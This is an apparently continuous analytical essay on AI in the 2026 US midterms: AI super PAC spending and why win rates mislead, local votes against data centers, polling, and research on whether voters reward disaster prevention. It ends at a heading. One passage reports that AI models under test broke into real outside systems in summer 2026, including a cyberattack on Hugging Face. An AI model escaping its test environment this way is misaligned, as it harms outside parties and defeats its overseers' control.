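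Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. The AI groups spent about $7.6 million in these races helping candidates who lost and $2.5 million helping candidates who won.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Seven of the eight Republicans helped by AI money lost, while both Democrats it helped won. Public First wanted stricter rules than Leading the Future, but the Republican it helped in Alabama lost, as did the one Leading the Future helped in South Carolina. Ricketts, the only Republican in the group who won, faced an independent, Dan Osborn, who had signed the AI Pact.

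### How a win rate misleads

Leading the Future took its strategy and some of its staff from Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by the crypto industry. Fairshake spent close to $200 million on the 2024 elections, supporting the industry's allies and attacking its critics in both parties. It claimed credit when one critic, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Republicans had also won the presidency and both chambers in 2024, so Fairshake's money was not the only possible reason the law passed.

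In 2026 a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

Those figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, close to Fairshake's own rate. But in the competitive races the rate is only 56%. Fairshake could have raised its overall rate to 96% by giving small sums to another 100 candidates who were certain to win, without winning any more competitive races.

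The rate also weights every race equally, so a $50,000 donation to a safe incumbent counts as much as the $64 million the crypto industry spent in Ohio, where Brown returned to the Senate. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent in 2026 backed candidates who lost.

Leading the Future's record in primaries needs the same caution. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, two hadn't yet had theirs, and only Jackson had lost. But many of its candidates were incumbents, who usually win, so the record is better evidence of how it chose candidates than of whether it helped them.

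### What would have happened without the money

The effect of campaign money is the difference between the actual result and the result if the donor had stayed out, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the donor. Leading the Future's ads may have narrowed Graham's loss, or they may have widened it by helping Andrews call her "Data Center Darline."

Win rates can't establish whether AI money helps candidates win, even across many races. Suppose the money raises a candidate's chance of winning a competitive race from 60% to 64%, a gain donors might consider worth paying for. Researchers would need more than 2,000 competitive races with the money and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No election has anywhere near that many. A better comparison would use vote shares instead of wins and match candidates who had similar prospects before the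 money arrived.

A rough comparison suggests that the Republicans in White's table would have struggled even without AI super PACs on their side. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*, a page of White's tracker, lists races in which AI super PACs spent nothing but AI companies or executives donated directly to a candidate. Two House Republicans on that list, Mike Lawler of New York and Zach Nunn of Iowa, held competitive seats, and both lost. Republicans were losing close races across the country, mostly because of prices and the Iran war.

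The direct donations also show that some donors weren't trying to change election results. AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,300 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both in seats that forecasters considered safe. In North Carolina's Senate race, they gave to both candidates. Donors who do this are more likely to be seeking access to the winner than trying to affect who wins.

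The tracker counts a super PAC's goal as met if a candidate the PAC supported won or a candidate it opposed lost, but that result may not be a victory on policy. By that definition, Leading the Future succeeded against Bores, although the district's voters chose another sponsor of the RAISE Act.

### The industry's account

AI companies and their allies differed in how they described the results. In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Altman's colleague Brockman was one of the largest donors. White found that after the election, the crypto and AI industries were not describing it as a defeat, even though most of their money in close races had helped losing candidates.

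*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but this goes further than the evidence does, because most of the Republicans either side supported in the closest races lost, including some Public First had backed.

Lawmakers have less reason to fear the Leading the Future network now that its biggest general election campaign has failed. But it finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

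## The data center votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against development in 40 of them. They acted more clearly on data centers than on any other part of AI policy that year. But a voter can reject a data center because of her power bill and have no view on whether companies should test frontier models before release.

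### What was on the ballot

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, covers 41 measures, nine of them non-binding. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers.

Some measures concerned a single site. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters decided whether to rezone four pieces of land for a data center. Other measures set general limits. Grove City, Ohio, decided to require a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists four other Ohio towns that banned data centers using more than 25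 megawatts.

A yes vote restricted data centers in 28 measures and allowed or supported them in 13, according to Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Voters approved 27 of the 28 restrictions and rejected all 13 of the other measures, so they weren't simply voting no to everything.

But these towns weren't typical. In a September count, residents had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot by petition, so most of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. Opponents had more trouble getting a vote in a larger area. In Ohio, a campaign for a statewide ban on large data centers failed to collect the 413,487 signatures it needed by July, although an October poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

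The pollster Alex Lundry tracked the measures on his own website and counted 47 on the same day, partly because he included seven moratoriums in Maine where Ballotpedia had three. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, found that the side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Its average share depended on what the measure asked:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restrictions |
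|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees from developers seeking certain tax breaks and passed with 87%.

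Restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. Some 430 people voted there, and about three-quarters of them opposed a rule under which large industrial projects would have needed an outside review and a public hearing to win approval. A law on testing frontier models would also set up a procedure, so its supporters have some reason to worry that voters would reject it too. But Harwood's rule was one of only five such measures, and it covered factories as well as data centers.

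### How quickly opinion changed

The share of voters who opposed having data centers in or near their community rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% by July 2026, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a survey of 1,100 likely voters. Support fell only from 33% to 27%, so most of the new opponents had presumably been neutral. The POLITICO Poll found that opposition to data centers within three miles of people's homes rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

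In the CBS exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans, Lundry reported. Large majorities in every Senate battleground state were opposed, according to CBS News. Earlier state polls had also found more opposition than support, by 51% to 30% in South Dakota and 47% to 24% in California (Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*).

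CBS News also concluded that opposition to data centers had benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents voted for them. But most opponents would have voted Democratic even if data centers hadn't changed any votes. Suppose 52 of every 100 voters always vote Democratic and 48 always vote Republican. If 87% of the Democratic voters and 62% of the Republican voters oppose data centers, the opponents include about 45 Democratic voters and 30 Republican voters. Democrats then get about 60% of the opponents' votes.

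### Abbott, Shapiro and other candidates who moved

In 2025, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, celebrated Google's plans for AI data centers in his state. During the 2026 campaign, he endorsed an audit of data center development and then made Texas the second state to pause construction. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this "an election time political ploy" in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Hinojosa, who had herself promised to halt new approvals, defeated Abbott in the election.

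Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had spent years courting data center investment. In August his Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers, and he then imposed strict new rules (Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026)). Shapiro won another term. If he imposed the rules because he feared losing votes, this is an example of electoral accountability. Mills reported that Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, told the Newsweek webinar he saw both governors' shifts as signs of public resistance but acknowledged he hadn't seen their internal polling.

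Other Republicans attacked data centers from the start of their campaigns. Tom Tiffany, the party's nominee for governor of Wisconsin, ran ads calling his Democratic opponent "data center David Crowley". Chuck Gray won a House primary in Wyoming after calling for a federal ban.

Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Ohio voters also returned Sherrod Brown to the Senate, by about five points, after he ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio".

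### Why data centers can't take the credit

Democrats gained seats almost everywhere in 2026, including places where data centers were not a major issue. Bonatesta reported that they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5. A Democrat running for governor of Ohio or Georgia would have benefited from anger about prices and the Iran war, whatever her position on data centers.

Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason suggested that Democrats had a hard time standing out by opposing data centers because candidates in both parties had turned against them. The ads may also have run in harder races. If so, the comparison can't show whether the ads helped or hurt.

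When pollsters asked voters directly how much data centers mattered to their vote, the results varied widely. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. But 90% said the same of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living and 74% of the Iran war. In a TrueDot.ai survey just before the election, only 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which put them 14th of 15 issues.

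TrueDot also tested how much the question's wording mattered by randomly splitting its respondents in half. It asked one half how far the candidates' positions on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether the positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. Lundry attributes the gap to people giving an issue some credit when the wording implies it mattered. NBC's 56% may be too high for the same reason. Brent Buchanan's finding that AI drove 1% of votes came from a question that allowed only one answer per person. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would presumably welcome a low figure, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss.

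Climate Power, a climate group on the other side, also released a poll by Hart Research and announced that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). Climate Power wants politicians to believe that opposing data centers wins elections. An advantage on an issue also isn't the same as votes gained, because a party's existing supporters tend to prefer it on most subjects.

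### What made data centers easy to vote on

People who live near a data center can see it, hear its cooling equipment and blame it, fairly or not, for a higher power bill. Voters can also reject a proposed 200-acre campus next to their subdivision, whereas they can't, as Lundry points out, vote down grocery prices. Frontier AI has caused harm too, including the cyber incidents of 2026, but most voters didn't experience it personally, and the worst harms that safety laws are meant to prevent haven't happened yet.

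Opponents could also point to a named project. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected terms for the village's negotiations with the company EdgeConneX. With frontier models, the public often learns a model's name only when the company releases it, too late for a campaign to demand testing beforehand. A company can also use a model internally without disclosing that it exists.

A local official can usually refuse a data center, because it needs zoning approval or permits. Some officials also control part of its cost to residents. In 2025 Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that sets utility rates, after one of the winning Democrats complained about "sweetheart deals" for technology companies (Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*). Mayors have no similar power over frontier models. The Senate draft described earlier would let federal officials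 block one, but Congress hasn't passed it.

A town that refuses a data center also protects its own residents. If Wilmington keeps one out, its residents avoid the noise even if the next town accepts it. But if one state blocks a dangerous model, someone elsewhere may still use the model to attack its residents, so most of the protection depends on what other governments do. A voter therefore has less to gain from her state's action on frontier AI than from her town's action on a data center.

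Finally, officials could put the decision to voters as a yes-or-no question. Boulder City, Nevada, asked voters whether to allow data centers on a particular area of land. Voters could decide the issue without weighing candidates' other positions, and in some places without relying on anyone's promise. After Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban earlier in the year, a local organizer told Governing that future city councils could not overturn it, even if developers paid to elect friendlier members.

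Voters do not always get to decide directly whether a data center can be built. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a vote on a project's tax incentives, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the two measures scheduled for December 1 concerned up to $55 billion in bonds for data centers and did not directly decide whether they could be built (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

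Frontier AI could meet this last condition more easily than the others. The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states let citizens propose laws by petition. A ballot measure could let voters decide whether companies should need independent approval before releasing frontier AI models in their state. Even if it passed, a federal law could override it, and Ohio's failed petition shows how many signatures a statewide campaign may need.

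### AI itself or the electricity bill

Voters may have used data centers to object to AI in general. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) calls them "a convenient proxy" for larger debates, including fears about jobs and people's lack of control over technology. People can fight a data center more easily than the release of an AI model because the building needs a local permit.

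Buchanan's focus groups give this view some support. Participants described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who spoke at the same webinar, also thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers. But he warned against dismissing their complaints about electricity and water as irrational.

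When pollsters ask for reasons, however, people most often cite local costs. In TrueDot's survey, 23% cited higher electricity bills as a concern about data centers, while 15% cited harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid, and 13% water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters thought they would pay more for electricity if a data center opened nearby.

Opposition to data centers also depends more on distance than it would if people were mainly objecting to AI. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centers nationally, 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least a quarter of the voters therefore opposed a data center in their town without opposing data centers nationally.

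Trump's supporters made a similar distinction in a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of home. So at least about a quarter of MAGA supporters wanted AI development to continue but would not support a data center nearby.

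Emerson's results are harder to explain by bills alone. Opposition in July was 79% among voters with postgraduate degrees but only 37% among those with a high school degree, who on average have lower incomes and would feel a higher bill more. Party may explain part of this gap, since highly educated voters lean Democratic and Democrats are more opposed. Environmental concern could also contribute, and it fits both explanations. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year (Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

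Some voters were angry about how officials made the decisions. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves. This complaint could carry over to frontier AI more easily than complaints about noise, because the public has even less say over which models companies build.

An experiment could separate the explanations better. Researchers could describe the same building to one random group as an AI data center and to another as a data center for video streaming and maps, and tell half of each group that the developer would cover any increase in local power bills. If opposition fell mainly when the developer paid, bills would be the main reason for it. If it fell mainly when the building was described as being for streaming and maps, the main reason would be AI. In Buchanan's focus groups, telling participants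 that data centers support GPS and Netflix did little to persuade some of them, which is weak evidence that their objections weren't only about AI.

The polls suggest that most opponents of data centers objected mainly to local effects, and that fear of AI added to the opposition. That limits what a candidate for Congress can conclude from the votes about frontier AI. She could satisfy many of these voters by making data centers pay for their own power and keeping them away from homes, without requiring companies to test the models trained there before releasing them.

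Some politicians have tried to connect the two issues. At a rally in front of an OpenAI and Oracle site in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed said that "we cannot approve any more of these until we have federal-level guardrails" (OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026)). A moratorium with that condition would give companies a reason to accept federal rules. But a voter who supports the moratorium would need to ask whether the guardrails include tests of frontier models or only limits on electricity and water use.

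## Whether voters reward the prevention of disasters

Voters could see the data centers they rejected in November 2026, but they wouldn't see an AI disaster that a safety law prevented. American voters have rewarded presidents' parties for spending money after floods and storms but not for spending it beforehand, although most people say in surveys that they prefer prevention.

### Why punishment works badly for rare disasters

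Suppose an official can take precautions that cut the chance of a disaster during her term from 2% to 1% (all numbers here are illustrative). Voters will remove her if the disaster happens and reelect her if it doesn't, so the precautions raise her chance of reelection from 98% to 99%. If she cares only about staying in office, she won't take precautions that also lower her chances by more than one percentage point in some other way, such as by provoking a super PAC to spend against her. But if the disaster would cost the country $1 trillion, the precautions are worth $10 billion per term on average.

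Voters also learn little about officials from results like these. Suppose 100 careful officials take every precaution, 100 careless ones take none, and each faces a separate risk. On average, one careful official and two careless ones suffer a disaster. If voters remove all three, they lose a careful official and reelect 98 careless ones.

If a disaster kills everyone or makes further elections impossible, voters can't remove anybody afterward, so the threat of removal gives the official no reason to prevent it. She still has other reasons, including her own survival.

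### Relief and preparedness in US counties

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how more than 3,000 US counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They measured federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county during the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to avoid mistaking its usual party loyalty for gratitude for the spending.

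Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The government's spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Preparedness spending nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing it by 1%, or $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, a saving of about $7.37 per dollar spent. When they added the savings in later cycles, discounted by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear, the total rose to about $15 per dollar. This is an average for past projects, and another dollar would probably save somewhat less if officials had already chosen the most urgent ones.

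Relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as money to clear debris, did not. A law on testing frontier models would protect everyone a little without paying anyone, so it looks more like the spending that voters ignored.

Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French mayors were less likely to win reelection after a natural disaster. Prevention plans significantly reduced the damage disasters did to towns' finances, but voters didn't reward mayors for them.

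### What voters say they prefer

American voters may not have noticed the preparedness spending, which was usually less than $2 per person over three years. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people about their preferences directly, in a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults. After explaining the difference between prevention and relief, they asked which the government should prioritize, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief.

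Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for reelection. Some had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention increased the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, while spending more on relief increased it by 1.5. None of the governors had an opponent, so the experiment probably overestimates how many votes prevention would win.

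These results may be compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. The survey told people what each governor had done, but real voters have to find out for themselves, and reporters have less reason to cover a levee that held than a rescue after a flood. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to tell voters about her prevention work, which makes them less likely to hear about it and reward it.

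Voters have usually supported prevention when it was on the ballot. From 1990 to 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures solely about disaster preparedness to voters in general elections, and voters approved nine. That is 82%, compared with 75% for legislatures' measures on all subjects over a similar period. If voters had rejected one more, the rate would have been 73%, so the evidence shows only that prevention isn't unusually unpopular.

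### When prevention looks suspicious

Better information might not be enough if voters doubt politicians' motives. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but don't know politicians' motives. These voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they reelect them and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

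Voters can have good reason to distrust politicians who propose spending on prevention, because the money can also enrich a politician's friends and voters may not learn for decades whether it did any good. Suppose 80 of 100 politicians are honest and 20 are corrupt. If 10% of the honest ones and 60% of the corrupt ones propose expensive prevention programs, the proposals will come from eight honest politicians and 12 corrupt ones. Voters are then right to be suspicious of anyone who proposes such a program. Honest politicians who expect this reaction will propose even fewer programs, which makes the remaining proposals even more suspicious.

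A voter could have similar doubts about AI safety laws. She might wonder whether OpenAI lobbied for mandatory national requirements in 2026 to prevent accidents or to burden its smaller competitors. However, Gilens and colleagues found little sign that such suspicion explains voters' behavior. Their respondents didn't consider the risk of misspent money a compelling reason to prefer relief.

### How long gratitude lasted after the Elbe flood

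Prevention often brings benefits only years later, so voters would need to remember it for years to reward it. In August 2002, about a month before a national election, the Elbe River caused the worst flood in modern German history. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government sent about 45,000 soldiers and created a €7.1 billion relief fund, and many victims had received money by the time they voted.

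Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, compared the change in support for Schröder's Social Democrats in flooded districts with the change in the rest of the country. They estimated that the government's response gained the party 7 percentage points in the flooded districts. About a quarter of that gain remained at the next election in 2005, and they detected none in 2009.

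They regard this as an upper limit on how long gratitude lasts, because voters could hardly have missed the help or forgotten who provided it. A senator who makes companies test their models in 2027 might prevent a disaster in 2035. If gratitude for cash and soldiers disappears in seven years, she can't expect much gratitude for preventing a disaster that her voters never experienced.

### Sharks and blame

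The official in the first example was certain to lose office after a disaster, but real voters may be less predictable. Political scientists have argued about this for years using the case of the sharks that killed four people off New Jersey in the summer of 1916. President Woodrow Wilson ran for reelection that November. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) defend their earlier finding that the attacks reduced his vote share by about 3 points in the state's four beach counties. They consider this "blind retrospection", in which voters punish a leader for something outside his control.

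In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2017) examined all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect on elections. They also applied Achen and Bartels's method to nearly 600 cases in which a coastal state voted without having had a shark attack. The method found a statistically significant "effect" in 27% of these cases, compared with the about 5% expected by chance.

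Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed sharks usually matter, only that the attacks mattered in 1916, when they emptied resorts in high season and people explicitly blamed Wilson. They also argued that coastal counties often vote differently from inland ones, so the 27% showed only that many things influence elections. But if coastal counties often swing for other reasons, a swing in 1916 is weak evidence that sharks caused it, which supports Fowler and Hall.

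Achen and Bartels's point about blame is more useful for thinking about AI. They report two other disasters for which nobody explicitly blamed the incumbents, and voters didn't punish them. Voters may even support their leaders more during a crisis. According to *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents*, French mayors and other local incumbents gained votes in 2020 in the areas the virus hit hardest.

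After an AI disaster, members of Congress could blame the company, the company could blame whoever misused its model, and the president could blame Congress. If shifting blame saved the seat of the official in the first example half the time, her precautions would improve her chance of reelection by only half a percentage point.

### The AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's tests led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In several incidents that summer, models under test got into real outside systems. LaCasse reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called the company's conduct "reckless". The incidents gave voters a warning about frontier AI without a catastrophe, so they are a rough test of whether a warning can make people vote on the issue.

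Americans were clearly worried afterward:

- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from September 18 to 21, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults held that view in late September, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.
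- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Even if concern rose as quickly as YouGov's headline suggests, the incidents may not have been the main cause. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Polls taken later that month can't separate the effects of his warning and the incidents.

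There is no sign of a similar rise in AI's salience. Before the incidents, 6% of voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top two issues. After the election, Cygnal found that AI drove only 1% of votes. The polls used different questions, so comparing them could miss a small rise, but probably not a large one.

Voters also didn't agree on which politicians to blame. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress during the incidents, yet AI was the only encouraging result for them in the New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild described in September. In Labow's survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In a race between a Democrat and a Republican, a voter who blames both parties equally can't punish one without helping the other.

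### What a promise adds

A promise lets voters judge an official by what she does, without waiting for a disaster. Suppose the official in the first example promised to vote for mandatory testing. Suppose also that if she breaks the promise, there is a 50% chance that voters find out, and that her chance of reelection falls by 5 percentage points if they do. Breaking the promise then lowers her chance of reelection by 2.5 points on average, whether or not a disaster happens, compared with only one point from the risk of being removed after a disaster.

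The 5-point loss is a guess. With a 50% chance that voters hear she broke her promise, the promise gives her a stronger incentive than the disaster does only if she would lose more than 2 points from being found out. AI drives about 1% of votes, so she might not lose that much unless voters who don't care about AI also punish her for dishonesty.

The promise also works in the extreme case, because voters can enforce it at an election held before the disaster. The promise can also help voters choose an official who wants to prevent disasters even without the extra point.

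Promises can get officials to act before a disaster, which punishing them afterward can't do, but voters have to rely on independent experts to judge whether the precautions are good enough. A senator could keep a promise to require safety tests by voting for a law whose tests are easy to pass, and the public might not discover the problem until a dangerous model had passed them.

### What a smaller incident would change

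Smaller incidents could make punishment by voters more effective because they happen more often and voters survive to respond. If precautions cut the chance of a serious but survivable AI incident during a term from 20% to 10%, and voters remove the official after three in ten such incidents, the precautions improve her chance of reelection by 3 points. This incentive reduces the risk of a catastrophe only if the same precautions also help prevent one. They might not. For example, she might require companies to isolate their test systems better, which could prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face without making more capable models safe to release.

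Voters can punish officials only for incidents they hear about, so laws that require companies to report incidents would also strengthen accountability.

Studies of natural disasters suggest that a warning can change votes, but perhaps not for long. After the 2021 floods in Germany, support for the Green Party rose nationwide but returned to its earlier level within weeks, according to *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*. Incumbents who promised money for reconstruction benefited. But in Switzerland, *Do Natural Disasters Help the Environment?* (Leemann and Baccini, 2021) found that floods increased voting for environmental protection. The Swiss often vote on policies directly, which may make it easier for them to act on a warning before they lose interest.

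People may also relax once they feel protected. King's College London's *Does exposure to natural disasters change the way people vote* describes research on Americans who had narrowly escaped hurricanes. They became more risk-averse and bought insurance, but then became less cautious again. A weak AI law passed soon after an incident could similarly reassure voters without making them much safer.

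A conditional promise could make the effect of a warning last longer. For example, a candidate could promise to vote for mandatory independent testing if another model under test breaks into an outside company's systems. Voters who care about the issue could then hold her to that promise after most people have forgotten the incident.

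## How public pressure becomes law

Public anger over an AI incident can fade within weeks, so it leads to a law only if politicians act quickly or fear that it will return. Voters can replace politicians, contact them directly, or turn to their state governments when Congress does nothing. In 2025 and 2026, public opinion probably helped stop Congress from blocking state AI laws, although much of the industry wanted them blocked. There is little sign that public opinion produced strict rules for frontier AI.

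### New politicians or changed minds

Policy can follow public opinion because voters elect different people, or because politicians see opinion changing and adjust before the next election. Political scientists call the second process rational anticipation. In *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995) measured how liberal the decisions of the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court were over time. All four followed changes in public opinion, though they differed in how closely and by which process. Because the study measured the public's general preference for more liberal or more conservative policy, it can't show whether Congress would respond to opinion on one subject, such as testing frontier models.

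In 23 states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compares 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 such laws in ten states with how their own districts later voted on the same laws. Legislators and their districts agreed 66% of the time. The figure for all laws is probably higher, since citizens mostly challenge laws that many people dislike.

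When legislators' ideology conflicted with their district's opinion, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive districts were no more likely to match their voters' opinion than those in safe ones. Neither media attention nor the prospect of running again made a clear difference.

This suggests that voters who want frontier models tested would do better to elect someone who already agrees with them than to pressure someone who doesn't. But many of the laws Matsusaka studied, such as those on same-sex marriage and the minimum wage, divided liberals from conservatives. Ideology gives a senator less guidance on AI testing, so pressure may have more effect. Politicians may also respond to voters by quietly dropping an unpopular bill before any vote, which a study of recorded votes would miss.

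### Opinions that voters don't have yet

Politicians may worry about what voters could come to think as well as what they think now. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress estimate how likely a vote is to anger people who aren't yet paying attention. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of student notes on the book, this anger is more likely when the effects are large and felt soon, when they are concentrated in one place, or when someone can explain the harm to the public.

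A senator who votes against AI testing might lose 0.2 points among people who already vote on AI. A one-in-ten chance that an accident and an opponent's ads will raise that loss to 5 points would add about 0.5 points to her expected loss. She would then have more to fear from voters who now ignore AI than from those who already care about it.

Politicians have acted on this kind of fear before. According to Zaller, President John F. Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls at the time did not show that voters felt so strongly. Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. But latent opinion can be used to explain almost any decision, because nobody can measure it beforehand.

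Arnold also described how congressional leaders protect members from angry voters. They can put an unpopular measure in a huge bill, so that voters can't easily connect a member's vote with its effects. They can also argue for the measure openly, or change it until enough members accept it. Supporters of preemption later tried all three.

### Phone calls and district polls

Constituents can influence a legislator between elections. In 2011, researchers ran an experiment with a coalition that wanted Michigan's schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly chose which state legislators would get calls about a bill on the issue. A consulting firm phoned those legislators' constituents, described the bill and connected anyone willing to support it to the legislator's office. The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator.

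*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) found that state legislators assigned to get calls from constituents were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill than those assigned none. Extra calls made no further difference, perhaps because state legislators hear from so few people about most bills. The effect didn't depend on the legislator's party or how competitive the district was.

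Bergan expected smaller effects on issues that get more publicity or divide the parties. AI testing hasn't clearly divided the parties, but Congress was paying close attention to it by September 2026. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do, so 22 calls would probably matter less to them.

Changing a few votes is also much easier than changing whether a bill passes. If 22 people call each of 50 legislators, and the calls raise each legislator's chance of voting for the bill by 12 percentage points, the bill gains an average of six votes for 1,100 calls. Those votes matter only if the bill would otherwise have fallen short by six or fewer. If one bill in ten is that close, a campaign needs about 11,000 calls for each result it changes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post with its own rough model, estimates that changing one result takes 17,000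 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress.

Legislators may also respond to information about their voters' opinions. Butler and Nickerson tested this in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* Before a special session in 2008, they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the other half to vote in line with local opinion.

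A later analysis suggested that the full effect was nearly twice as large because legislators had passed the information on to colleagues. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew that conclusion after finding an error in his own code, but the withdrawal does not affect the original result.

However, legislators may not seek out such information. In a field experiment for his doctoral dissertation, Kalla found that most state legislators did not care to learn about public opinion and therefore misjudged what their constituents believed. Together, the two experiments suggest that advocates should give legislators poll results from their own districts shortly before a vote. A national poll published months earlier showing support for AI safety is easier to ignore.

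### ControlAI and the British government's promise

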